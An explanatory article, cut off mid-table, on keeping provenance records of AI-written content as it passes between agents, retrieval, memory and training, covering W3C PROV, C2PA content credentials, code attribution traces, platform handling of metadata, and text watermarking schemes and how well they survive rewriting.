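# Keeping track of machine authorship when AI outputs feed other AI systems

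## How one AI system's output becomes another's input

Keeping track of machine authorship means recording that an AI system produced all or part of a piece of content, and which system it was, and keeping that record as people and programs copy, summarise and publish the content. Such a record is called provenance, and it covers where the content came from and what has happened to it since. When a person asks a chatbot a question and reads the answer, there is little to track, because the reader already knows that a machine wrote it. Problems arise when the next reader is another AI system, which is now common.

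A chatbot runs on a large language model (LLM), a program that has learned from a very large body of text how to continue a text plausibly. The model uses what it learned in training and the text in its context window, which has a limited size, counted in tokens (words or pieces of words). The context window holds the user's question, the developer's instructions and anything else the surrounding software adds. A tool is a function, such as a web search or a database query, that the model can call by writing a request in a set form. The software runs the tool and puts the result into the context window. A model that does this repeatedly, choosing each next step itself, is an agent. *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". A pipeline is a sequence of agents and tools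 in which each step uses the output of earlier steps.

### Four routes from output to input

The most direct route is a message from one agent to another. The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent using multiple AI agents* describes a working example in which a lead agent plans a search and launches several sub-agents to look for information in parallel. According to Anthropic, such a sub-agent may process tens of thousands of tokens and then return a summary of 1,000 to 2,000. The lead agent does not see the rest. Apart from the user's request, it works largely from machine-written text, and it cannot tell who wrote the original pages if the summary leaves that out.

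Tools bring in text from outside the pipeline, most commonly through search. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. The software fetches documents and puts them in the context window, and the model answers from them. Many of those documents are machine-written. Druck and Smith (2026), in *RAG Collapse*, collected the pages that ChatGPT cited for about a thousand questions. They used a detector, a program that estimates from the text alone whether a machine wrote it. It classed 38.9% of the pages as wholly or partly machine-written in January 2026, and 42.7% in June. Druck and Smith work at a marketing firm, and most of their questions ask for the best product, business or similar, which are the topics marketers have most reason to publish on. On their other questions, the January share was 20.6%. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, found a similar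 share, roughly 16%, using a different detector. They put 712 questions on politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The share therefore depends heavily on what people ask, and all of these figures are subject to detector errors.

Druck and Smith also looked at what happens when a model retrieves its own work. They had a version of GPT-5.2 answer each question ten times from a handful of web pages, expanded one of the answers into an article, replaced one of the pages with the article, and asked again. The ten answers all named the same set of products or places for about 3% of the comparison questions before the swap and 22.8% after it. The model also cited its own articles more often than expected from their share of the pages. The prompt gave each page a number and a title but no web address, so the model had no record of authorship.

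A third route is memory. When a conversation nears the limit of the context window, Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code has the model summarise the conversation, then starts a fresh window from the summary. The summary keeps design decisions and unresolved bugs but drops redundant tool outputs. Agents also write notes to a file and read them back after the window has been reset. Even though the agent wrote the notes itself, a note such as "sales rose 12%" looks the same whether the agent calculated the figure, copied it from a government site or made it up.

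One model's output can also become another's training data, because developers train language models largely on text from the public web. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and estimated that about 24% of crawlable pages in August 2026 contained text that a model had written or edited. They corrected for false alarms by measuring how often their detectors flagged pages from before 2022, when there was hardly any such text. The share has been growing by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 in the two years before. Machine-generated training content is called synthetic data, and the best-known worry about it is model collapse, in which models degrade when trained over successive generations on earlier models' outputs.

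Messages, retrieved pages and notes all reach the model as text in a context window, and a developer could in principle label each one. Training, by contrast, adjusts the numbers inside the model, and afterwards, as Druck and Smith point out, the model cannot trace an answer to a particular document in its training set. A developer who wants to treat machine-written pages differently has to identify them before training starts.

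### Three questions under one label

The usual label for machine-written content, some version of "AI-generated", conflates three questions: whether a machine wrote it, which machine did, and what sources it drew on.

Machine authorship is less clear-cut than the label suggests. Visokay and colleagues count text that a model generated together with text that a model revised. A page that someone drafted by hand and then polished with a chatbot therefore falls into the same 24% as a page that no human has read.

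Even when a classifier can tell that a machine wrote a text, it may not be able to tell which machine. Armstrong (2026), in *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing*, trained classifiers on texts about financial risk from seven language models, then had another model rewrite the texts. A classifier picked the right model for 98.7% of the originals, but only 53.1% after paraphrasing and 29.0% after a rewrite in the style of company filings. Blind guessing would score about 14%. Classifiers still told machine text from human text almost perfectly after both rewrites. That result is weaker evidence, because the human texts were paragraphs from filings made in 2019 or earlier while the machine texts were summaries, and a classifier could have learned to separate the two kinds of document. Armstrong limits the claim to this comparison for much the same reason. The drop in accuracy at identifying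 the model doesn't depend on the human texts.

Tracking machine authorship also requires agreement on what counts as one machine. *AI Identity* (2026), a paper on standards for AI agents, separates an agent's provenance (its model, that model's training data and whoever deployed the agent) from the provenance of its output. Three agents in one pipeline may well run on the same model with different instructions, in which case the model's name won't identify the agent that introduced an error.

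The label "AI-generated" doesn't show where a text's content came from. A model's accurate summary of a census table gets the label, while a number that a chatbot invented goes unlabelled if a person types it out, even though the summary is safer to rely on. To tell the difference, readers need to know the text's lineage, which is the chain of earlier content it derives from.

### The lineage of one figure

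A vocabulary for lineage has been around since well before ChatGPT. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, laid it out in W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013). PROV, as people call the standard, has three basic types:

- An *entity* is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file, a dataset or one version of a web page.
- An *activity* is something that happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities, such as searching or editing.
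- An *agent* is anything that bears some responsibility for an activity. This is broader than the AI sense of the word, because people and organisations count as well as running software.

Relations in the past tense connect entities and activities. An activity "used" one entity, and another entity "was generated by" that activity. The relation that matters most for lineage is "was derived from", which links an entity to an earlier one that shaped it. W3C's *PROV Model Primer* (2013) gives the example of a blogger who spots what looks like an error in a newspaper's chart of crime statistics. She follows the record from the article to the chart, then to a table of figures grouped by region, and finally to a government dataset. She also learns who grouped the figures and which chart company that person worked for.

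Suppose a company uses AI agents to write a report on home heating. A research agent searches the web and finds a trade association's estimate, based on a survey of 400 installers, that heat-pump sales grew 12% last year. A second agent summarises the finding, and a third writes the report. A human editor publishes it on the company's website. A crawler, a program that collects web pages in bulk, copies the report, and a developer trains a new model on the copy.

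| Activity | PROV agent | Entity used | Entity generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching | Research agent | Trade association's page | Finding: "up 12%, survey of 400 installers" |
| Summarising | Summary agent | Finding | Summary: "sales rose 12%" |
| Writing | Report agent | Summary | Report |
| Publishing | Editor | Report | Web page |
| Crawling | Crawler | Web page | Archived copy |
| Training | Model developer | Archived copy, among a great many others | New model |

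In PROV notation, the link the second agent makes is `wasDerivedFrom(summary, finding)`. In this chain, the association's page is a retrieved document, the finding and the summary are messages, and the archived copy is training data. If the report agent saved the summary and came back to it a week later, the chain would also include memory.

PROV's strict definitions are useful here. If the editor corrects the web page next month, the corrected page is a new entity, and the archived copy still derives from the old one. PROV also distinguishes using something from deriving from it. W3C gives the example of a painter who mixes some paint but never applies it. The activity used the paint, but the picture does not derive from it. Similarly, the research agent may have opened nine other pages that did not influence the finding. The distinction applies even more to training. The training run certainly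 used the archived copy, but that alone doesn't establish that this page influenced the new model.

PROV was never meant to record whether one piece of content supports or contradicts another. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of provenance for AI agents, adds both relations because a tool output can influence a decision without justifying it. The survey also keeps three of PROV's relations (use, generation and derivation) and makes four others more precise. A complete lineage would take a reader of the report back to the 400 installers, but the reader would still have to judge whether 400 installers are enough to speak of sales in general.

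### Where the record can sit

PROV specifies what a provenance record contains but not where to keep it. There are four possibilities, any of which could apply to the heating report.

The record can be stored as metadata, which is information kept with the content but not part of its words or pixels. One example is a content credential, a signed statement in the C2PA format of how a file was made or edited. Egami (2026), in *A Prompt-Aware Structuring Framework for Reliable Reuse of AI-Generated Content*, proposes a more ambitious package, attached at the moment of generation, that holds the prompt, the context, the model's settings and a confidence estimate. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) proposes that web pages include their origin, their chain of derivation and how much human oversight they received. With a scheme like that, the summary agent could pass on "sales rose 12%" in one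 field and the association's page in another. However, the metadata is lost when someone copies only the text.

A record of a text's origin can also sit inside the text itself. It may be a watermark, which is an invisible statistical pattern in a model's word choices that a holder of the key can detect, or a visible attribution, such as a footnote or a phrase like "according to a survey of installers". Both survive simple copying, but a rewrite can remove them. A footnote that an agent generates is also only the agent's own account of its source. Wang and colleagues rank such self-reported links as the weakest sort of provenance, since a cited page may not support the sentence that cites it.

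The third place is an outside log. The software that runs the agents can record every search, tool call and message as it happens, without relying on the agents' own reports. Such an execution log would show that the research agent opened ten pages, but on its own it may not show which one supplied the 12%. The log also stays with the company, so the crawler never collects it, and an outsider who does see it has to trust the company not to have altered it. Wang and colleagues found no mention of tamper protection in the descriptions of the logging systems they reviewed.

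Often, though, there is no record, and anyone who wants to know a text's origin must infer it from the text itself. They can use detectors, or attribution, which tries to identify the agent or model that produced the text. Armstrong's figures indicate how quickly attribution can fail after a rewrite. Even a perfect detector would only flag the company's web page as machine-written and would not help trace it to the trade association.

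W3C's reasons for keeping these records include judging whether to trust information, settling ownership and rights, checking that a process met its requirements, and reproducing a result. Egami also worries that models will pass on errors and licence violations as they reuse each other's output. Some people have reasonable objections to keeping the records. Wang and colleagues note that detailed records take storage and labour, make systems more complicated, and expose private information. The prompt, which Egami would attach to every text, may be the most confidential thing about it. Some writers may also fear stigma. Someone who has a model correct their grammar in a second language may well prefer no label to one that readers take to mean a machine wrote the whole text.

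## Metadata attached to files, documents and code

Provenance metadata is most mature for images and video, where the main format is the content credential. An industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), maintains the format. Its members include Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and several camera makers. Text and code are harder to label, so developers have come up with other methods for them.

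### What a content credential contains

Suppose the company with the home-heating report wants a picture for it, and one of its agents asks an image generator for a heat pump beside a house. If the generator supports credentials, its software adds one before returning the file. C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to identify synthetic and non-synthetic content* (2026), a guide to version 2.4 of the standard, describes the parts. The software goes through roughly these steps:

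1. It writes *assertions*, which are individual statements about the file. One of them lists the actions that produced the file, starting with `c2pa.created` for a new image, along with the time and the name of the tool.
2. It computes a *hash* of the file, a short code that comes out differently if even one byte changes, and stores the hash as another assertion. This "hard binding" ties the credential to one exact file.
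3. It writes a *claim*, which lists the assertions.
4. It signs the claim with a private key. A certificate identifies the holder of the key, and anyone can use it to check the signature.
5. It packs everything into the image file, or into a separate file that accompanies the image.

If someone later alters an assertion, the signature check fails, and if someone alters the picture, the hash no longer matches. But a hash can't cover the credential that contains it, so the software leaves a range of bytes out of the calculation. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) criticises C2PA for offering no guarantees about changes inside that range, and argues that a sound system would detect a change to any part of the file, including its other metadata.

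According to *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026), a valid signature shows that nobody has changed the statements since the signer made them. But it can't reveal an event that nobody recorded, or show that a photographed scene is what it appears to be.

The most useful field for tracking machine authorship is the source type. C2PA takes the values from the International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), a standards body for the news industry:

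| IPTC value | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `trainedAlgorithmicMedia` | A model made the whole file, without existing media as a main input |
| `compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia` | A generative model added to, corrected or enhanced the file |
| `compositeSynthetic` | The file combines several elements, at least one of them from generative AI |
| `humanEdits` | A person made the change |

A credential for a newly generated file must include the tool's name but not the model's. The model's name goes in a separate AI-disclosure assertion, which is optional and requires only the type of model. A credential can therefore identify a design app without revealing whose model the app called.

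A credential can also list *ingredients*, the earlier content used to make the file, and give each one of three relationships to the file. `parentOf` marks a file that the tool opened and changed. `componentOf` marks one that the tool placed inside a larger work, such as a logo on a poster. `inputTo` marks input to a computational process, such as an AI model, and covers the prompt, a style reference image, the random seed and the model's training dataset. C2PA treats these inputs as context, not as material that the new file contains, which is close to PROV's distinction between using something and deriving from it.

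### When a second model edits the picture

The agent now sends the picture to a second model, which adds snow to the roof. The editing tool should open the file, read its credential and write a new one that lists the original picture as the parent. The table compares that outcome with what happens if the tool doesn't read the credential or if the credential is already missing.

| | Generator's credential | Editing tool's credential, original read | Editing tool's credential, original not read |
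|---|---|---|---|
| First action | `c2pa.created` | `c2pa.opened` | `c2pa.opened` |
| Next action | None | `c2pa.edited` | `c2pa.edited` |
| Tool | Image generator | Editing tool | Editing tool |
| Source type | `trainedAlgorithmicMedia` | `compositeWithTrained-AlgorithmicMedia` | `compositeWithTrained-AlgorithmicMedia` |
| Parent | None | Original picture, linked to its credential | Original picture, no credential |

 

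The two versions of the editing tool's credential differ only in the parent, but this matters because the composite source type covers both a photograph that a model has touched up and a picture made without a camera. C2PA's example of the type is a human's photograph combined with AI-generated imagery. Someone checking the snowy picture can follow the link back and learn that the house never existed. If the link is missing, the checking software can only report that the parent's provenance is unknown, and the person might reasonably take the house for a real one.

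C2PA partly solves this problem by letting the editing tool put a source type on the ingredient if the tool knows that the picture came from a model, perhaps because it called the generator itself. The source type preserves the fact of machine authorship, but not the signed history behind it.

Worse outcomes are possible. A tool might sign the snowy picture as newly created, which would drop the original from the record. That would misuse `trainedAlgorithmicMedia`, but the signature would still be valid. A tool without support for credentials might save the picture with none, or copy the old credential into the new file, where the hash mismatch would at least reveal that something had changed.

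### What reaches the model

A model that receives an image usually does not receive the credential attached to it. Version 2.3 of the C2PA technical specification (C2PA, 2026) distinguishes a file's digital content, such as its pixels, from its metadata. In a JPEG image, the credential sits in separate segments of the file. When someone uploads the image to a chatbot, software typically decodes it into pixels and passes only those to the model. Similarly, a search tool typically passes on only the words it extracts from a web page. Even a highly capable model has no access to a credential unless other software reads it from the file and puts the result into the context window.

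The Decoder's *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos* describes one informal test of whether ChatGPT could detect a credential. The reporter gave ChatGPT, apparently running GPT-5.2, a video with a valid credential from Sora, OpenAI's own video generator. ChatGPT replied confidently that the clip had no credentials. OpenAI also confirmed to the media analysis company NewsGuard that ChatGPT could not determine whether content was AI-generated.

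Developers can build a check for AI-generated content into the product around a model. Google's Gemini recognised the company's own images in all five of NewsGuard's tests by using an invisible watermark called SynthID, but it missed 78% of Sora videos without their visible watermark.

### Plain text and Office documents

Plain text has no separate place for metadata. A paragraph copied from a chat window contains only characters, so any record of authorship has to go among them.

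C2PA version 2.3 added a way to embed a credential in text. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, includes 256 invisible characters called variation selectors, which normally select a form of the character before them. A byte also has 256 possible values, so software can write a whole credential as a string of variation selectors, one for each byte. The visible text stays the same, and the string can survive copying and pasting.

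Embedding a credential in text as invisible characters takes a lot of space. An example in C2PA's specification sets aside 4,213 bytes of a file for the credential, and a credential of that size would add at least 4,213 invisible characters to a text, even a one-line message. A model that received these characters undecoded would get a long run of meaningless symbols. If someone copies only part of the text, the excerpt may leave out the credential or include it with a hash that no longer matches.

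Constable and Hadley (2026), in *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text*, object that C2PA's scheme breaks Unicode's rules for variation selectors. Unicode has deprecated or abandoned several attempts to put metadata in invisible characters, partly because they can disrupt searching and display. Constable and Hadley accept that C2PA's design is unlikely to cause those problems. According to *c2pa_unstructured_text*, a software library that implements the method, the specification reserves it for cases where nothing else is feasible. Web pages and source code have their own methods.

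Microsoft (2026) combines three kinds of mark in Microsoft 365, where its Copilot assistant writes and edits documents. If the report agent had used Copilot to create the heating report as a Word file, the file could carry a C2PA credential. The credential might be lost when the human editor first changed the file, because the C2PA standard doesn't yet support Office editing and co-authoring.

Office adds its own provenance marker, an identifier stored inside the file that remains as people edit and share the document in Microsoft 365. The marker indicates that AI assisted with the file or some of its content, but not which parts. A report that Copilot wrote entirely could carry the same marker as one in which it fixed a single paragraph.

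The third mark is a watermark in the generated words. Only this mark stays with text copied out of the file, and checking it requires the model provider's detection tool. Microsoft warns that rewriting the text, converting the file or saving it in another app can remove or alter provenance information, and that the marks do not record who wrote each part.

### Code

Programmers need to track authorship within each file, since one file may contain lines from several people and several models. Most keep their code in Git, which stores each set of changes as a commit with a short message. The simplest way to credit an AI assistant is to end that message with a trailer, a line in a fixed format such as `Co-authored-by:` followed by the assistant's name. Some coding assistants, including Claude Code, can add one automatically.

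A trailer covers the whole commit, so it doesn't show whether the assistant wrote one line or all of them. Developers can also delete it or forget to add it. An agent that later opens the file won't see the trailer unless it looks up the file's history. Even then, as Thoughtworks' *Agent Trace* (2026) notes, Git's `blame` command can show that a line changed but not whether a human, an AI or both changed it.

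Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI agents, published *Agent Trace* (2026), a draft specification for recording the authorship of code line by line. Each trace record lists files and ranges of lines, and can give the contributor as human, AI, mixed or unknown. It can also include the model's name and a link to the conversation that produced the code. In Cursor's example, one Claude model wrote lines 42 to 67 of a file called `parser.ts`, and GPT-4o wrote lines 10 to 25 of another.

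To find out who wrote a line, a developer uses `blame` to identify the commit that last changed it, looks up the trace for that commit, and finds the range that contains the line. An optional hash of the range helps locate code that has moved. The link to the commit is the weak point, because developers often reorganise their history before sharing it, which gives commits new identifiers. Cursor leaves each tool to handle this. It also does not specify where to store the traces, so a copy of the code may not include them.

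The Agent Trace specification is still at an early version, 0.1.0. Its own sample records would fail its validation rule, which accepts version numbers like "1.0" but not "0.1.0". Agent Trace can help a team that trusts its own tools, but the format has no signature field, so an outsider has little protection against a false record.

C2PA's alternative for code is to put a signed credential in a comment. *c2pa-structured-text 0.1.1*, another software library, lists comment styles for languages including Python, JavaScript and SQL. An agent that reads the whole file would receive the comment, but it would still need software to decode the credential and check the signature.

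### What platforms keep

Credentials are only useful to later readers if they survive publication. For *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), Washington Post reporters made a video with Sora, confirmed that it had a credential, and uploaded it to eight large platforms. None of them kept the credential or let users see it. Only YouTube disclosed that the video was altered or synthetic, in a description that viewers had to click to open. Eight failures out of eight is a poor result, but the test used one clip and the default settings, so it can't give a general failure rate.

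Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, ran larger audits that instead measured whether platforms showed users a label. For its October 2025 audit, it published 516 posts with AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest had the highest rate, at 55%.

Indicator repeated the exercise in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. Labelling had improved on every platform except Instagram, which labelled 15 of 105 images. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third.

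Companies don't all write and read the same metadata. IPTC explains that OpenAI and Google put the source type in a C2PA credential, while Meta puts it in an ordinary photo metadata field. LinkedIn reads C2PA but apparently not the ordinary field, and Instagram does the reverse. Pinterest reads both, but it missed Google's credentials, which use a different version of the C2PA specification from OpenAI's. IPTC recommends that generators write the source type in both places.

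A visible label is of limited use to another AI system. A platform can read a credential, show its users a label and still serve the file without the credential, so a crawler that collects only the file would get no record of machine authorship. Indicator's audits don't measure how often this happens, and The Washington Post's test is more than a year old. Platforms may have improved since then, particularly given the labelling rules that Indicator expected to take effect in California and the European Union in the summer of 2026.

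A file can also lose its credential without passing through a platform. The Decoder's reporter found that Sora's download button preserved the credential, while right-clicking and choosing "Save as" produced a video without one. For this reason, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats a credential as evidence only when it is present, so a missing one doesn't suggest that a human made the file.

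### Recovering a lost credential

One remedy when a platform strips a file's metadata is what C2PA calls a durable content credential. The generator stores a second copy of the credential in a searchable database and embeds an identifier in the picture's pixels as an invisible watermark. A checker can then read the watermark and use the identifier to retrieve the stored copy.

Fingerprinting can find a picture's stored credentials without changing the picture. Software computes a set of properties from the image and searches a database for a close match. This can work on pictures that never had a watermark, provided someone has stored their credentials and fingerprints.

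Both methods tolerate some changes to the file, so they are less exact than a hash. A fingerprint can match a near-duplicate, so the retrieved credential may describe a slightly different picture. Checking the original hash can't show whether this has happened, because the check will fail even if the platform has only compressed the image. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) describes robust watermarks as reliable enough to hold a pointer to a credential, but recommends them only for information that is not critical to security.

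When another AI model edits an image, for example by adding snow to a roof, it may regenerate much of the image, and the watermark may not survive. Watermarks are therefore more dependable for a picture that a platform has compressed than for one that has passed through several models. *Editing Away the Evidence* (2026) recommends using such edits to stress-test any signal hidden in content, and being open about when the signal fails.

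An outside agent can use an invisible mark only if it has a tool to read it. When The Washington Post ran its test, OpenAI had a tool that could detect invisible marks in Sora videos, but only its own staff could use it.

### The privacy objection

A provenance record that stays with content wherever it goes can also expose the person who made the content. WITNESS's *C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk* makes this case using the experiences of journalists, human rights defenders and filmmakers. WITNESS, a human rights group that works with video, has also taken part in C2PA's work on preventing harm. The report uses seven scenarios to examine how provenance systems could enable identity disclosure, behavioural profiling and surveillance, which are WITNESS's main concerns.

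C2PA's guiding principles, which WITNESS set out in a presentation, address part of the objection. The specifications must not require the identity of the person or organisation behind a statement. They must also let creators, editors and publishers remove sensitive information before sharing a file, as long as later participants can tell that someone removed it.

Leaving a photographer's name out of a credential may not be enough to protect their identity. C2PA's example for a photograph includes camera details and the GPS location, which could identify a photographer at a protest. The signature is also a problem, because C2PA bases trust on the signer's identity. Paquin (2026), in *Privacy for C2PA signers*, considers a photographer who documents human rights abuses and wants to show an affiliation with a news agency while staying anonymous. The agency would also prefer not to be able to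 identify the photographer, since a government could then force it to reveal the name. Paquin explores pseudonymous and fully anonymous ways of signing for such cases.

Prompts can be confidential too, so C2PA advises developers to get consent before embedding one as an `inputTo` ingredient. Consent would be harder to get when an agent writes prompts from a user's emails, because the user may never see the prompts.

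## Watermarks in machine-written text

A watermark, unlike metadata, stays with the words when someone copies them out of a file. It works because a language model often has several equally good ways to continue a sentence. After "heat-pump sales grew", the next word could be "strongly", "sharply" or "steadily". Normally the choice is random. In watermarked text, it depends on a secret key and the preceding words, so anyone with the key can later check whether the words match what the key would produce more often than they would by chance.

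### The green list

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, proposed a scheme that is simple enough to work through by hand. It operates on tokens, but the steps are easier to follow if each token is a whole word. Before the model picks a word, the software does this:

1. It hashes the previous word together with the secret key, and uses the result to start a random number generator.
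2. The generator splits the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The green list's share of the vocabulary is γ, which is often one half.
3. The software adds a fixed bonus, δ, to the model's raw score for every green word.
4. The model picks its next word using the adjusted scores.

The split looks random, but the same key and previous word always produce the same two lists. A bonus of 2 multiplies a green word's odds against a red one by about 7.4. If "strongly" is green, "sharply" is red, and the two were equally likely before the bonus, the model now picks "strongly" over "sharply" 88% of the time. The bonus matters much less when one word is already almost certain. If the last word was "Barack" and "Obama" has a 99.9% chance of coming next, that chance only falls to 99.3% even when "Obama" is red and every alternative is green.

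A detector doesn't need the model. It works out the green list for each word in the text and counts how many words are on their lists. Someone who knows nothing about the lists will pick a green word a fraction γ of the time, so the detector measures how far the count exceeds that, in standard deviations:

z = (green words − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

For a text of T = 200 words with γ = 0.5, chance alone would give about 100 green words, with a standard deviation of 7.1. A text with 130 green words is 30 above that, so z is 4.2. Kirchenbauer and colleagues set the threshold at 4, which an unmarked text would pass about three times in 100,000. The detector has to count a repeated phrase only once, because otherwise a person who keeps using a phrase that happens to be green could trigger a false alarm.

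In a test by the watermark's developers, 200-token texts averaged 159.5 green tokens, and the detector caught 98.4% of them. The texts it missed were typically ones in which the model had reproduced memorised text, which left few token choices for the watermark to influence.

### SynthID-Text's tournament

The green list changes the model's probabilities, which can make the writing slightly worse. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, introduced a scheme from Google DeepMind that can avoid this. SynthID-Text, as they call it, holds a small knockout tournament for each word:

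1. The software hashes the last four tokens together with the key to get a seed.
2. The seed gives every word in the vocabulary a score of 0 or 1 for each round of the tournament.
3. The software draws candidates using the model's own probabilities. A two-round tournament needs four draws, and a likely word can come up more than once.
4. The candidates meet in pairs. The one with the higher score for that round goes through, and a coin toss settles ties. The overall winner becomes the next word.

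Suppose the four draws after "heat-pump sales grew" are "strongly", "sharply", "strongly" and "steadily", with these scores:

| Candidate | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| strongly | 0 | 1 |
| sharply | 1 | 0 |
| steadily | 1 | 1 |

"Sharply" beats the first "strongly", "steadily" beats the second, and "steadily" wins the final. If the previous four tokens were different, the scores would change and "strongly" might win. Averaged over all possible seeds, each word comes up exactly as often as the model's probabilities imply. A word the model would never use can't win, because it never enters the draw.

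Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30 rounds. Running these literally would require over a billion draws for each token, but software can get an equivalent result by adjusting the probabilities directly. On a small Google model, the watermark made generation 0.57% slower. To detect the mark, a program averages the scores of all the tokens over all the rounds. The average is about 0.5 for unmarked text and higher for marked text.

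Google also tested the scheme on nearly 20 million live responses from Gemini. The share of thumbs-up ratings with and without the watermark differed by 0.01%, which was not statistically significant. In *Watermarks Without Verification*, Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026) independently tested the scheme on two openly available models and found that it affected prose no more than changing the random seed did. For code, one model's programs passed their tests 60.7% of the time with the watermark and 63.8% without it, while the other model showed no measurable loss. The complaint that watermarks ruin code therefore looks exaggerated, at least for this version of the scheme.

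### Which models now carry a watermark

Google has watermarked text from Gemini's consumer products since 2024. The practice became much more common in August 2026, when EU rules on marking AI output took effect. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) describes the Claude watermark as a version of SynthID-Text, part of a family of methods that goes back to a 2022 proposal by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Anthropic applies the watermark worldwide, and users can't turn it off.

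Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, a support page, lists 19 models with text watermarks, going back to Claude Opus 3. The mark covers output from the API (the interface that developers build on) and from Claude Code, so it also covers messages that Claude-based agents send each other. However, six of the older models may not mark text reliably if the developer has changed the settings that control how random the word choices are, which could matter for agents.

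OpenAI followed in October with a method called textGrain. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) describes text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations. Rijo's *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (2026) reports that the company planned to mark eligible ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU within weeks. Developers anywhere can switch the watermark on in the API for some models, but it is off by default. A pipeline that uses Claude could therefore have every message marked, while an otherwise identical one that uses OpenAI's API has none marked.

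*textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (2026) explains that textGrain combines the green list with Aaronson's approach, in which the key supplies the random numbers. The combination leaves the model's probabilities unchanged and makes its output less repetitive, but the mark is harder to detect.

Microsoft watermarks text in Microsoft 365, and about 190 organisations have signed the EU's voluntary code on marking AI content. Neither measure covers someone who runs an openly available model on their own computer. Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that enforcing watermarks on such models is difficult.

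### Facts, code and short passages

A watermark depends on free choices between words, so it is spread unevenly across a text. Anthropic gives the example of "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia…", where only "Mathematica" is correct and there is nothing to mark. Similarly, in the heating report, the agents can vary the words around "12%" but not the figure itself, so the part that a reader most needs to trace has no mark of its own.

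Code generally has a weaker watermark than prose for the same reason, although comments leave the model some freedom. If Claude only corrects the grammar and punctuation in someone's draft, the watermark covers just those few changes and may be too weak to detect. A translation by Claude has a full watermark even if a person wrote the original, because Claude chooses every word. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* points out that a press team that drafts a release by hand and has Claude translate or tidy it could end up with an AI signature on the document. Anthropic says its watermark can't distinguish text Claude wrote from text Claude heavily edited.

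Watermarks are also easier to detect in longer passages. Nemecek and colleagues set their detector to flag 1% of unmarked texts by mistake, and it found the SynthID-Text mark in 39% of 200-token prose passages. At 400 tokens, it found the mark in 56% of passages from one model and 59% from the other. On code, it did barely better than guessing. Rijo reports much higher figures from OpenAI for textGrain at the same false-alarm rate, about 80% at 200 tokens and 95% at 400. Those figures are for writing about psychology, and OpenAI got substantially lower rates for mathematics.

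This doesn't show that textGrain is twice as good, because the tests used different models and texts, and Nemecek and colleagues used a simple averaging detector although a trained one exists. In agent systems, a sub-agent's summary of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens gives a detector a fair amount of text to analyze, but a message like "sales rose 12%" is too short for it to detect a watermark.

### What is left after another model rewrites the text

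Suppose a second model that doesn't know the key replaces 70% of the words in the 200-word text, which had 130 green words. On average, half of the 140 new words will be green, which gives 70. If the 60 remaining words are still green at the old rate of 65%, they add 39. The expected total is 109, so z falls from 4.2 to about 1.3, a score that roughly one in ten unmarked texts would reach.

Even this estimate is optimistic, because a word's list depends on the word before it. A surviving word is certain to keep its colour only if the preceding word also survived. If the replacements fall at random, that is true of just 9% of the words, and the expected score is about 0.4. SynthID-Text uses the four preceding tokens, so scattered changes do even more damage. Randomly changing a quarter of the tokens would leave only about 24% of all tokens intact with their context also intact. Real edits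 tend to leave whole phrases unchanged, which preserves more of the watermark.

A watermark survives editing better in a longer text, because more evidence of it accumulates. In the optimistic version of the calculation, a 2,000-word text with the same proportions would still score 4.0 after the rewrite. The amount of editing needed to remove a watermark therefore depends on the length of the text and the detector's threshold.

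The published measurements point the same way, although each covers a different scheme:

- OpenAI's detection rate for textGrain drops to 17% once a quarter of the words change, as Rijo reports.
- In *WoE Wrote It?* (2026), a model from another family paraphrased texts with an experimental watermark. The detector then found the mark in 34.9% of the texts from one model and 57.0% of those from another. The paraphrases stayed much closer in meaning to the originals than a second answer to the same prompt did.
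- *Chainwash* (2026) is closest to a pipeline, since it passed 1,605 texts through up to five successive rewrites by other models. The detector found the watermark in 87.9% of the originals. In the worst case, about 95% of those had lost it after five rewrites, with their meaning largely preserved. The texts came from a diffusion language model, which does not write strictly from left to right as most chatbots do, so the exact figures may not carry over to Claude or ChatGPT.

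Nemecek and colleagues conclude from earlier research that a watermark does not survive translation. A summary should preserve less of the watermark than a paraphrase, because it drops most of the original words and the summarising model chooses nearly all the rest. The exception is a summary that quotes long passages word for word.

Some researchers are trying to mark the meaning of sentences instead of individual words. *SAMark* (2026), which does this, had the highest detection rates in its own comparison with ten other schemes when models paraphrased whole paragraphs. This approach could make watermarks much more useful in pipelines.

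### One text, two keys

So far the second model has had no watermark. Now suppose that the research agent in the heating example runs on Claude and the report agent runs on Gemini, with Google's watermark switched on. The company then has Claude proofread the report and translate it into German. If the passages are long enough to test, and Gemini keeps none of Claude's phrasing, the two companies' detectors should give these results:

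| Latest step | Anthropic's detector | Google's detector |
|---|---|---|
| Claude writes up the finding | Mark | No mark |
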